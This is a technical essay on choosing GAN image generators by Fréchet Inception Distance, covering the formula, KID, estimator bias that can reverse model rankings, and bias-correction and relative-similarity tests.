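# Choosing between GAN image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance, and when the lowest score picks the wrong model

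## What FID measures and how it is used to choose a generator

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a neural network built to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of numerical features, and FID compares the means and covariances of those features between the two sets. The score is 0 when the means and covariances match exactly, and it rises as they move apart. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to judge generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. Researchers have since applied it to other kinds of generator, including diffusion models.

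Training GANs produces many candidate generators, and the usual rule is to keep the one with the lowest FID. The rule is appealing largely because GANs provide little else to judge them by.

### Why loss and likelihood do not settle the choice

A GAN's generator, G, takes a vector of random noise z and turns it into an image G(z). Its opponent, the discriminator D, takes an image and outputs a probability that the image is real. In the original design, which Goodfellow and colleagues set out in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), training alternates between a step that makes D better at separating the two kinds of image and a step that makes G better at getting its images past D. Both steps act on the same quantity:

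V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E stands for an average. Updates to D raise V and updates to G lower it.

V is an unreliable measure of a generator's progress because it also depends on the discriminator. *InfoGAN* (2016) restates the result that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the probability densities of real and generated images. If the generator is perfect, this is ½ for every image and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. But V also equals −log 4 whenever the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, however bad the generator is. The losses of two separately trained GANs are even harder to compare, because each generator trained against a different discriminator.

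Training also has no natural end point. Its target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can lower its own loss by changing alone. Developers look for this equilibrium with gradient descent, a method for finding low values of a cost function. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) notes that gradient descent may fail to converge when it is used to find the equilibrium of a game.

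The traditional way to compare generative models is by likelihood, the probability density a model assigns to real images held out from training. A GAN can produce images but has no direct way to compute this density. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015), Denton and colleagues used a Parzen window estimate, which they considered the best available substitute. This method centers a narrow Gaussian on each of many generated images and sums the Gaussians to estimate the density at each held-out image.

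The Parzen window estimate is a poor substitute for the true likelihood. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) applied it to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats (units of log-likelihood in natural logarithms), while a crude model based on k-means clustering scored 313, so the estimate ranked the crude model above the data. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites work in which annealed importance sampling, another way to estimate a model's likelihood, was about a hundred times more accurate than Parzen windows and good enough for comparing generators.

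Even an exact likelihood would not pick out the model with the best images, though. Theis and colleagues show this by mixing an excellent model p with a source of white noise q, so that 1% of samples come from p and 99% from q. The density of the mixture at any image x is at least 0.01·p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats below that of p. The log-likelihoods of models of 32 × 32 pixel photographs can differ by thousands of nats, so this loss is comparatively small, even though 99% of the mixture's samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a very low likelihood on new ones.

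### From images to a score

FID needs only images, which a GAN can supply in any number. The calculation starts from a reference set of real images and a batch of generated ones. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set for the first and 50,000 images for the second. The steps are these:

1. Resize every image to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size on which Inception-v3 learned to classify.
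2. Run each image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers that the network produces at its last pooling layer, just before it assigns the image to a class. These are the pool features.
3. For each set, work out the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features. This gives a mean vector m₁ and covariance matrix C₁ for the real images, and m₂ and C₂ for the generated ones.
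4. Insert the four into the formula below.

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common software libraries shrink images differently in the first step, that some leave jagged artefacts, and that these differences alone change the features and the score.

FID uses a classifier's features because pixel values are a poor basis for comparing images. Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs by two pixels, which the eye barely notices, and found this was enough to give an image a different nearest neighbour in pixel distance. Heusel and colleagues wanted features relevant to vision, so they took them from a network trained to recognise objects.

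In the formula, ‖m₁ − m₂‖² is the squared straight-line distance between the two mean vectors. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ denotes a matrix square root. If the features are uncorrelated, both covariance matrices are diagonal, and the second term reduces to the sum over all 2,048 features of (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are a feature's standard deviations in the two sets.

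With a single feature, FID can be calculated by hand. Suppose the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the generated values follow N(0.5, 0.8²). The means differ by 0.5, which contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The variances are 1 and 0.64, so the second term is 1 + 0.64 − 2√0.64 = 0.04, which equals (1 − 0.8)². The FID is therefore 0.29, and most of it comes from the shifted mean rather than the generator's lack of variety.

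In practice, pool features are correlated, so the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices matter. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets. If they are uncorrelated among the real images but have a correlation of 0.6 among the generated ones, the formula gives about 0.21. A generator can therefore match the mean and variance of every feature and still have a higher FID because its features are correlated differently. With 2,048 features, each matrix has roughly two million distinct variances and covariances, all of which must be estimated from the available images.

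### The distance behind the formula

The formula is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions, which is the smallest average squared displacement needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. In the one-feature example, the rearrangement that achieves this minimum moves each real value x to 0.5 + 0.8x. The displacement is 0.5 − 0.2x, and the average of its square is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, as before.

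Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability laws. Fréchet considered all the ways two random quantities with given separate distributions could vary jointly, and took the smallest average discrepancy between them. Dowson and Landau later derived the formula for multivariate Gaussians, which FID uses. The Fréchet distance between curves, used in computational geometry, is a different measure that goes back to Fréchet's 1906 thesis. Papers report the squared distance as FID. Squaring doesn't change the ranking of models, but a model with half the FID of another isn't half as far from the data.

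Pool features do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They can't be negative, and Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) observed in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. Heusel and colleagues used the Gaussian for convenience. Two distributions are the same if the averages of a rich enough family of functions, such as all polynomials of the features, are equal under both. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues kept only the first- and second-degree polynomials, which amounts to comparing means and covariances. They then chose the Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it assumes the least.

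FID is a stand-in for the distance between the feature distributions themselves. Wu cites a theorem of Gelbrich's showing that, for any pair of distributions, the Gaussian formula gives a value no larger than the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance. The value can be much smaller. For example, if a real feature takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often, and the generated feature follows N(0, 1), both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives 0. The true squared distance is about 0.40 because the generated values are spread along the whole line, while the real values lie at two points. The shortfall may differ between generators, so ranking models by FID may not give the same order as ranking them by the true distance.

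### Population and estimated FID

The means and covariances above can be exact or estimated from samples. The population FID uses the exact feature means and covariances over all the images the generator can produce and over the wider distribution from which the real dataset was sampled. Nobody can compute it for a real GAN. Papers report the estimated FID, which uses finite samples and changes slightly when someone draws new ones.

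Estimated FID is also biased, meaning that its average over repeated samples differs from the population value. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that this is easy to see for a generator that matches the data perfectly. Its population FID would be 0, and estimates can come out above 0 but never below it, so their average would be too high. This example doesn't show how large the bias gets or whether it differs between models.

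FID can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model in two ways. The estimated FID may rank two models incorrectly when the population FID would rank them correctly, which is a sampling problem that enough images would fix. If the population FID also ranks them incorrectly, using more images only makes the incorrect ranking more certain.

### What developers choose with it

In *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison*, Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2019) describe the common practice of fixing a distance measure in advance, estimating it for every candidate, and choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate. The candidates may be snapshots of a single training run, runs with different settings, or finished models from different papers. Heusel and colleagues used FID for all three in the paper that introduced it.

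They proposed a training rule with separate learning rates (step sizes) for the generator and the discriminator. For one standard GAN design, they computed the FID after every 1,000 updates and stopped training when the FID of the best models no longer fell. Regular measurement mattered because the last snapshot of a run can be much worse than an earlier one. On two of their four image datasets, every run with the older, single learning rate eventually diverged.

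They also used FID to tune the learning rates, looking for the largest values at which the score still fell steadily. They used a different distance for their one experiment on text, where FID does not apply. Parmar and colleagues note that a project may involve hundreds of model variants and snapshots, and that asking people to judge the images from each would cost far too much.

They then used FID to rank the methods. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, their rule scored 12.5 and the old one 21.4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the scores were 36.9 and 37.7. Each score is the best from a search over learning rates and stopping points, so any errors from using FID to make those choices carry over into the final ranking. The gap on CIFAR-10 is also much smaller than on CelebA, so a smaller error could reverse the ranking there.

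*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared a range of GAN algorithms and found that most could reach similar scores given enough tuning and random restarts. If that is right, a published ranking often depends on small differences, and a lower score may reflect a bigger computing budget more than a better method.

### MMD and KID

FID has a close relative, which uses the same features but a different distance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that expresses how similar two items are. Its square is the average similarity within the first distribution, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them:

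MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. With some kernels, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between pool features under the cubic polynomial kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features, 2,048.

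This kernel does not have the Gaussian kernel's guarantee. With one feature, multiplying out the cube shows that KID equals three times the squared difference between the averages of x, plus three times that between the averages of x², plus the squared difference between the averages of x³. For N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 0.8²), KID is about 1.96 and FID is 0.29. The two metrics use different scales, so scores can be compared only within the same metric. Unlike FID, KID includes third powers, which carry information about skewness, but it includes no higher powers.

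KID's main attraction is that it has a simple unbiased estimator, which averages the similarities between images, leaving out each image's pairing with itself. The estimate can fall above or below the population value but is right on average. For a very good generator it can therefore be slightly negative, even though it estimates a squared distance. Both FID and KID remain in use. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), for example, uses both to compare predicted images of cells with experimental ones.

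### A yardstick other than FID

We can say that choosing the lowest FID gave the wrong model only if we have a standard other than FID for which model is right. If "closest to the data" simply meant "lowest population FID", every mistake would be a sampling error by definition. Using KID as the standard instead raises the same problem. Lim and colleagues define the best model as the one with the smallest value of whatever discrepancy the tester has picked, so a different discrepancy can give a different best model.

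Experimenters avoid this problem by building candidates whose distance from the real data they already know. One way is to use modes, which are distinct groups of images, such as smiling and non-smiling faces. A dataset's or model's mixing proportions are the shares of its images that fall into each mode. If the real data are half smiling and half not, and every candidate draws its faces from the same pool of real photographs, then a candidate with a 51:49 mixture is closer to the data than one with a 60:40 mixture. That ordering doesn't depend on Inception-v3 or on any formula for comparing features.

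FID depends on mixing proportions, but only weakly when they are nearly right. The mean of the features over a mixture is the weighted average of the means of its modes, so raising the share of smiling faces from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the overall mean by a tenth of the distance between the non-smiling and smiling means. The first term of the FID formula squares this shift, giving a hundredth of the squared distance between the two means. At a share of 0.51, it is one ten-thousandth. Lim and colleagues built five candidates around known mixtures of this kind, and in 73% of trials the candidate with the lowest estimated FID was not the closest one.

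Mixing proportions are only one way to define closeness, and a developer who cares mostly about sharp pictures might prefer another. To judge sampling error alone, one can compare estimated scores with the population FID if the distributions are simple enough to calculate it. Bińkowski and colleagues did this with one-dimensional Gaussians, where each candidate's exact score can be calculated from two means and two standard deviations.

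## The case for choosing the model with the lowest FID

Choosing the model with the lowest FID can work even if FID is an imperfect distance, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. An error that adds two points to every candidate's FID leaves the order unchanged, and an error that swaps two nearly equal models does little harm. Candidates can also differ so much that even a fairly crude measure could rank them, as with the sample portraits Heusel and colleagues show from GANs with FIDs of 500, 300, 133, 100, 45, 13 and 3.

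### Tests on damaged images

To check that FID rises as images get worse, Heusel and colleagues damaged real portraits by known amounts. They computed the reference means and covariances from all of CelebA, then drew 50,000 of its portraits at random and applied six kinds of disturbance. They tested each kind on undamaged images first, then at three increasing strengths.

| Disturbance | What it did | Strengths |
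|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blended each image with random noise | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | Smoothed each image | Standard deviation of 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Covered parts of each image with five rectangles | 25%, 50%, 75% of the image size |
| Swirl | Twisted each image around its centre | Swirl parameter of 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper noise | Turned random pixels black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
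| Contamination | Replaced portraits with photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of image | 25%, 50%, 75% of the set |

FID rose at every step in all six tests. Unlike the other five, the contamination test leaves each image intact and changes only the make-up of the set, so it shows that FID can respond to the mix of images as well as to their quality.

Heusel and colleagues knew the right order in advance, so their tests are good evidence that FID rises as images get worse. They are weaker evidence that FID can be used to choose between real candidates, because each test varied one fault at a time and in large steps. Even the mildest contamination replaced a quarter of the portraits. A developer may have to compare a generator whose images are slightly blurry with one that slightly distorts faces, and the tests don't show whether FID gives a sensible ranking when the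 faults differ.

### The advance over the Inception Score

Heusel and colleagues ran the same tests on the Inception Score, an earlier measure that Salimans and colleagues had proposed in 2016. It uses the class predictions of Inception-v3 instead of its pool features:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to class y for a generated image x, and p(y) is the average of that probability over all generated images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the network assigns most of the probability to one class for each image and the images together cover many classes.

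The Inception Score doesn't use real images. Suppose that the real data are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and that the network classifies every image with certainty. The real images then have an Inception Score of about 1.38. A generator that produces cats and dogs in equal numbers scores higher than the real data, with 2, the maximum for two classes. Its FID would be worse for this mismatch, because its mean features would differ from those of the real images. Lucic and colleagues also point out that a model that generates only one image per class can have a perfect Inception Score but will have a bad FID.

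The Inception Score rewards variety across ImageNet's classes, which makes it particularly unsuitable for portraits. Replacing portraits with ImageNet photographs should raise the score even though the set becomes less like CelebA. Heusel and colleagues subtracted the score from its largest possible value to get a distance that should have increased with damage. Instead, the distance fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell as the damage grew.

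Lucic and colleagues point out that a "memory GAN" that stored all its training images would score perfectly on both FID and the Inception Score. A developer therefore can't use either measure to determine whether a generator has learned to produce anything new.

### A large comparison of GANs

Lucic and colleagues tested FID before using it to compare GANs. They varied the number of classes in a sample from one to ten, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. FID was extremely sensitive to missing classes. This matters because GANs often fail by producing only a few kinds of image. However, a missing class is much easier to detect than one that appears slightly too often or too rarely.

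Lucic and colleagues also recalculated FID with features from VGG, another image classifier. On CelebA, the two versions ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.9 for FIDs below 200, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Over such a wide range, they could still disagree about the best few models. VGG and Inception-v3 both learned from ImageNet, so their agreement doesn't show that a very different network would agree, a question Lucic and colleagues left open.

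The main comparison in "Are GANs Created Equal?" covered seven GANs that differed mainly in their loss functions, plus a variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains without a discriminator. The researchers used the same network architecture as far as possible and trained each method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They tried 100 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for each method on each dataset. They measured FID after every five passes through the data, using 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, and kept the best score from each run. They then retrained the best setting of each method 50 times from different random starting weights. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor of the type they used.

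No GAN was consistently the best. WGAN-GP, a variant with an extra penalty on the discriminator, had the lowest average FID on CelebA, at 30.0, but the highest of the seven GANs on MNIST, at 20.3. The VAE came last on all four datasets, which Lucic and colleagues attribute to its blurry images.

The finding that most GANs can reach similar FIDs with enough tuning holds better on some datasets than on others. The average FIDs of the seven GANs ranged from 21.5 to 30.7 on Fashion-MNIST, but from 30.0 to 65.6 on CelebA. WGAN-GP had the lowest average on CelebA, so a developer working with portraits would have had good reason to prefer it.

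### Best scores and fixed budgets

The lowest FID found in a search tends to fall as the search gets longer, so the amount of tuning matters. Lucic and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling their 100 runs. With fewer than about 15 hyperparameter settings, all the models reached a similar minimum FID. A "bad" model with a large tuning budget could also beat a "good" one with a small budget.

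Suppose that the FIDs of method A's runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, while those of method B have a mean of 52 and the same standard deviation. On average, the lowest FID will be about 44 in five runs of A and about 41 in 50 runs of B. B then appears better, although A would usually have the lower score if both had the same number of runs.

Lucic and colleagues therefore argue that papers should compare the distributions of FID under a fixed computational budget, and that the minimum alone is meaningless for comparing methods. This criticism doesn't affect the rule for choosing a single generator. If FID ranks individual models correctly, a developer who already has all 55 generators should take the best one from B, but would be wrong to conclude from this that B is the better method to use next time.

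A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), applies this advice. It compares the FIDs of the top 5% of trained models from each method. It also simulates a practitioner who can train only k models, repeats this 1,000 times and averages the lowest FIDs. Both summaries still treat a lower FID as better, but they also show how much training it takes to reach one.

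### How developers apply the rule

The papers on StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for its portraits, show how researchers use FID to design a generator and choose a training snapshot. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared six versions of their design by the lowest FID each reached during training. On FFHQ, a dataset of portraits from Flickr, the score fell from 8.04 for the baseline to 4.40 for the final version. The last change lowered FID by only 0.02 on FFHQ and raised it from 5.06 to 5.17 on another portrait dataset. They still kept the change, which gave users finer control over the images, so FID was not their only consideration.

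For the next version of StyleGAN, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, selected the snapshot with the lowest FID from each training run. They then computed that snapshot's FID ten times with different random seeds and reported the average. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) reports that StyleGAN's FID can often vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, so the choice of snapshot can considerably affect the score.

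People who train GANs for other purposes use the same rule. *Re-Training StyleGAN* (2020) describes models that produce synthetic face datasets. The final model for each dataset was the one with the best FID on 50,000 images. *PetroGAN* (2022) generates microscope images of thin slices of rock. Its developers watched FID level off during training and chose the model with the lowest score.

Even researchers who regularly follow the rule make exceptions. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2020) uses KID to select snapshots for small datasets, one of which had only 1,336 portraits, because bias dominates FID when real images are scarce. For CIFAR-10, the paper returns to FID but reports the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from five runs, which is closer to what Lucic and colleagues recommend than a single best score.

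### Why papers of 2026 still report FID

FID remains a standard way to compare new GANs with other generators. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports an FID of 1.56 for its largest model on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. In the same comparison, BigGAN scores 6.95, a later StyleGAN 2.30, and the best one-step diffusion or flow model 1.72. *ROAD* (2026), which trains a one-step generator with a GAN loss alone, reports FID alongside measures of how well images match their text prompts and how much people are likely to prefer them.

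FID is worth keeping partly because it costs far less than human ratings. The hyperparameter search by Lucic and colleagues required nearly 29,000 FID measurements, each on 10,000 generated images. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) call automated metrics indispensable where large human studies are impractical, and also value them for providing a reproducible baseline. Another team can recalculate a published model's FID, whereas new raters may have different tastes.

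The other main reason to choose by FID is that the scores can be compared with earlier work. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) follows previous papers in comparing 50,000 generated images with the ImageNet training set. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same Inception-v3 features and reference statistics as prior work, explicitly to make the results comparable. The researchers also used FID to select a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the requested class, trying 51 values for each model and reporting the best score.

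FIDs are comparable only when they are computed by the same procedure. Karras, Aila and colleagues reported that their GAN had an FID on CIFAR-10 of 2.92 without class labels and 2.42 with them, using 50,000 generated images and all the training images. Three other groups working on the same idea had used 10,000 generated images and 10,000 validation images. Under that procedure, the scores for Karras and colleagues' GAN rose to 7.01 and 6.54. Anyone who compared the 7.01 with the 2.92 might have mistaken the difference in procedure for a large improvement in the model.

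Small differences between today's best scores need similar care. *The FID Lottery* (2026) repeated the training and sampling of one family of generators with different random seeds and found that FID varied by about 1.3% (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The paper presents this result as guidance for measuring FID properly, not as an argument against using it. If the same percentage applied to Hyun and colleagues' GAN, the standard deviation would be about 0.02, twice the gap between its score of 1.56 and the 1.55 of a much slower model in their comparison.

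*FeaTok* (2026) notes that real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training set. By FID, Hyun and colleagues' generated images are therefore closer to the training images than unseen real photographs are. *FeaTok* warns that generators can reach such scores with images that are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Its main results use a newer distance that combines several sets of features, and it includes FID for comparison with older models. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) likewise uses a distance based on 14 image encoders as its primary metric. FID is still the most widely shared metric, but some researchers no longer rely on it to decide which model is best.

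### What must be true for the rule to work

Choosing the lowest FID will reliably give the right model if four conditions hold:

1. The estimated FIDs must put the candidates in the same order as their population FIDs, at least at the top. Lucic and colleagues note that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the population value as the number of images grows, so comparisons with large enough samples are sound. With smaller samples, a bias that differs between models can change the order.
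2. Means and covariances must be enough to find the model closest to the data. The feature distributions may differ in other ways, as long as those differences wouldn't change the choice.
3. The pool features must register the differences between images that matter for the task, without giving too much weight to ones that don't.
4. A single number must be enough. If one model produces more realistic images and another covers more of the variety in the data, the balance that FID strikes between fidelity and coverage must suit the developer's purpose.

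## The view that bias and sampling error cause the wrong choices

One explanation for the wrong choices is that population FID ranks generators correctly, and the errors come only from estimating it with finite samples. If so, developers can keep using FID and need only more images or a better estimator.

Chance error makes the score vary between batches of images, so two models with close scores may change order from one evaluation to the next. Repeating the evaluation reveals this error but not the bias, which differs between models and can therefore reverse their ranking.

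### Why the estimate is too high

Suppose a generator is perfect, so the real and generated values of a feature both follow N(0, 1). Any batch of generated values will still have a mean slightly different from 0 and a standard deviation slightly different from 1. These errors roughly cancel over many batches, but FID squares them, so they add to the score.

Bińkowski and colleagues derived the average estimate for one-dimensional Gaussians. If the evaluator knows the real mean and standard deviation exactly, the excess over the population FID works out at roughly

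(s² + ½sr) / m

where s is the standard deviation of the generated values, r is that of the real values and m is the number of generated values. For the perfect generator this is 1.5/m, or 0.00003 with 50,000 images.

The excess is far larger with 2,048 features. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then at 50,000 images errors in the means add only about 0.04 to the score, while errors in the covariance matrix add about 21. Even a small error in any entry of the matrix raises the score. Real pool features produce a much smaller excess, but the covariances are still the main reason FID needs so many images.

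In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how the error grows when the features are Gaussian and the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance. With d features and n images, the bias can be of the order of d²/n, so twice as many features may require four times as many images for the same bias. The variance is only of the order of d/n + d²/n², so repeated estimates can agree closely and still be much too high.

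No estimator can remove the bias completely. To prove this, Bińkowski and colleagues considered a model that takes a share α of its images from one source and the rest from another. The average of any estimator that uses a fixed number of images is then a polynomial in α. But the mixture's FID contains a standard deviation, the square root of a quadratic in α, which is generally not a polynomial. The proof does not rule out an estimator whose bias is too small to matter.

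### How the excess can reverse a ranking

The dependence on the model follows from a short calculation by Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. FID is a smooth function of averages over the generated images. Write I for one such average, I + e for its estimate from N images, and G for the function. Then

G(I + e) ≈ G(I) + eG′(I) + ½e²G″(I)

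The error e averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of e² is C/N, where C reflects how much the quantity varies from one generated image to the next. The bias is therefore about K/N, where K = ½C·G″(I). K differs between generators because their images vary by different amounts.

Suppose that model A has a population FID of 10.0 and a K of 20,000, while model B has a population FID of 9.8 and a K of 30,000. With 10,000 images, A averages 12.0 and B averages 12.8, so A looks better. With 50,000 images, both average 10.4, and with 100,000, A averages 10.2 and B averages 10.1. In general, the averages are equal when the number of images equals the difference in K divided by the difference in population FID.

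A model that matches the real data exactly can have a higher average FID estimate than one that doesn't. In an example from Bińkowski and colleagues, the real data follow N(0, 1), model B matches them exactly, and model A has a standard deviation of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of generated values. With m = 10, A's standard deviation is 0.9 and its population FID is 0.01, while B's is 0. But the average estimates are about 0.140 for A and 0.155 for B. A scores lower because its values vary less, which makes its mean and standard deviation easier to estimate.

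Ten images are too few for a realistic GAN evaluation, so Bińkowski and colleagues built a second example that resembles real features from Inception's pooling layer. It has 2,048 features drawn from Gaussians, with negative values set to zero.

| | Gaussian before the replacement | Population FID | Estimate, 50,000 images | Estimate, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mean 1, variance 1, uncorrelated | 0 | – | – |
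| Model 1 | Mean 0, variance 1, uncorrelated | 1123.0 | 1133.7 (sd 0.2) | 1128.0 (sd 0.1) |
| Model 2 | Mean 1, variance about 3.4, correlated | 1114.8 | 1136.2 (sd 0.5) | 1126.4 (sd 0.4) |

Model 2 is closer to the data by population FID. But with 50,000 images, all 100 estimates for Model 1 were lower than all 100 for Model 2, so choosing the lowest score would have picked the wrong model. With 100,000 images, the order was right in all 100 trials. By the K/N rule, the order should become correct somewhere between 65,000 and 80,000 images. The mistake is hard to notice because the standard deviations are small, which makes a gap of 2.5 look decisive even though the biases are 10.7 and 21.4.

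This example proves that 50,000 images don't guarantee the right order, but it doesn't show that wrong orders are common. Both models are terrible, with scores above 1,100, and their population FIDs differ by less than 1%.

Chong and Forsyth looked for the same effect in trained GANs. They plotted FID against 1/N for several well-known designs and found straight lines, as the K/N rule predicts, but the slopes were very different. Those GANs generated different kinds of image, so nobody would rank them against each other. The better evidence is a pair of GANs with identical architectures that they trained independently. Which of the two had the lower FID depended on the sample size.

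They went too far in concluding that people should never compare generators by FID at a fixed number of images. If the population FIDs differ by more than the biases do, the average FIDs will be in the right order.

### Extrapolating to an infinite number of images

Because the bias is close to K/N, an evaluator can measure it and subtract it. Chong and Forsyth's method has five steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their pool features.
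2. Choose 15 sample sizes at regular intervals between 5,000 and 50,000.
3. For each size, draw a random subset of the images and compute its FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores, with 1/N on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

"Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them" estimates the FID a generator would get with infinitely many images. That score can't be computed directly, so the paper tests its method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000. The predictions were very accurate. The paper also replaces random noise inputs with a Sobol sequence, which spreads the inputs more evenly. For one GAN, this cut the standard deviation of the score at 50,000 images from 0.058 to 0.044.

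In principle, two sample sizes are enough to remove the K/N term. Chen and colleagues describe a method that splits N images into a third and two thirds, doubles the FID of the larger part and subtracts that of the smaller, which cancels the term exactly. In the table above, doubling the estimates at 100,000 images and subtracting those at 50,000 gives 1122.3 for Model 1 and 1116.6 for Model 2, which is the correct order. The split estimate is noisier, with three times the standard deviation of an ordinary estimate from all N images if the variance of FID is proportional to 1/N.

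Fitting a straight line also leaves some bias, which in the worst case is proportional to d³/N². Chen and colleagues developed two estimators to reduce it. VALE fits a curve instead of a line and gives less weight to the noisier scores. RTD uses separate batches of images to estimate the correction terms directly. They tested both on seven ImageNet generators with three kinds of feature, using scores from 300,000 images as the standard. At 50,000 images, either VALE or RTD had the lowest average error for each kind of feature. The ordinary estimate was sometimes noticeably too high even at 300,000 images.

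### What real photographs score

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) computed the FID between random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs and the full training set of 1.2 million. The scores were 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000, which give an idea of how large the bias is in practice.

Vashist and colleagues, who propose a measure that reports fidelity and coverage separately, see this as a weakness of FID. The smallest subset contains less than 1% of the training images, but its FID would normally be considered very strong for a generator. They conclude that a low FID requires only the right means and covariances, and that a model could achieve a low score by memorising images or over-representing common modes.

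Sampling theory offers a simpler explanation of the numbers. A random subset comes from the same distribution as the full set, so the population FID is 0 and the entire score is bias. Multiplying each score by its number of images should therefore give the same K, and the results are 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different distributions. If the 10,000 photographs are treated as a sample from all of ImageNet, the population FID is 0 and the score of 4.13 is entirely error. A generator that could produce only those 10,000 photographs would have a population FID of 4.13, because they would be its whole distribution. An evaluator who drew 50,000 images from it would get a score of about 5, better than the 6.95 that Hyun and colleagues list for BigGAN. The experiment therefore supports the warning about coverage, but bias alone would produce the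 fall from 4.13 to 0.85.

Bińkowski and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10. FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images and still falling as the sample grew, while KID was close to zero with only 2,000.

A bias of 0.85 at the usual 50,000 images is large compared with today's best scores. Hyun and colleagues' GAN, for example, scores 1.56 on ImageNet, and more than half of that is bias if its features vary about as much as those of real photographs. The bias affects the ranking less than it affects the scores, because two generators that both closely resemble the data will also have similar values of K.

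### Testing whether one model is closer

A better estimator still doesn't tell a developer how large a difference must be to mean anything. A relative test does. *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (2015) introduced one based on MMD. It starts from the hypothesis that model P is at least as close to the real data R as model Q is, and looks for evidence that Q is closer:

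1. Take n images from each model and n real images. Compute the unbiased estimates of MMD²(P, R) and MMD²(Q, R), using the same real images for both.
2. Subtract the second from the first to get S. A positive S favours Q.
3. Estimate the variance of √n·S. This is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance, all scaled by n. The covariance matters because both estimates use the same real images and so share some of their error.
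4. Choose a significance level α, the acceptable rate of false alarms. Declare Q closer only if √n·S is greater than its estimated standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(1 − α), a quantile of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 1.64 for α = 0.05 and 2.33 for α = 0.01.

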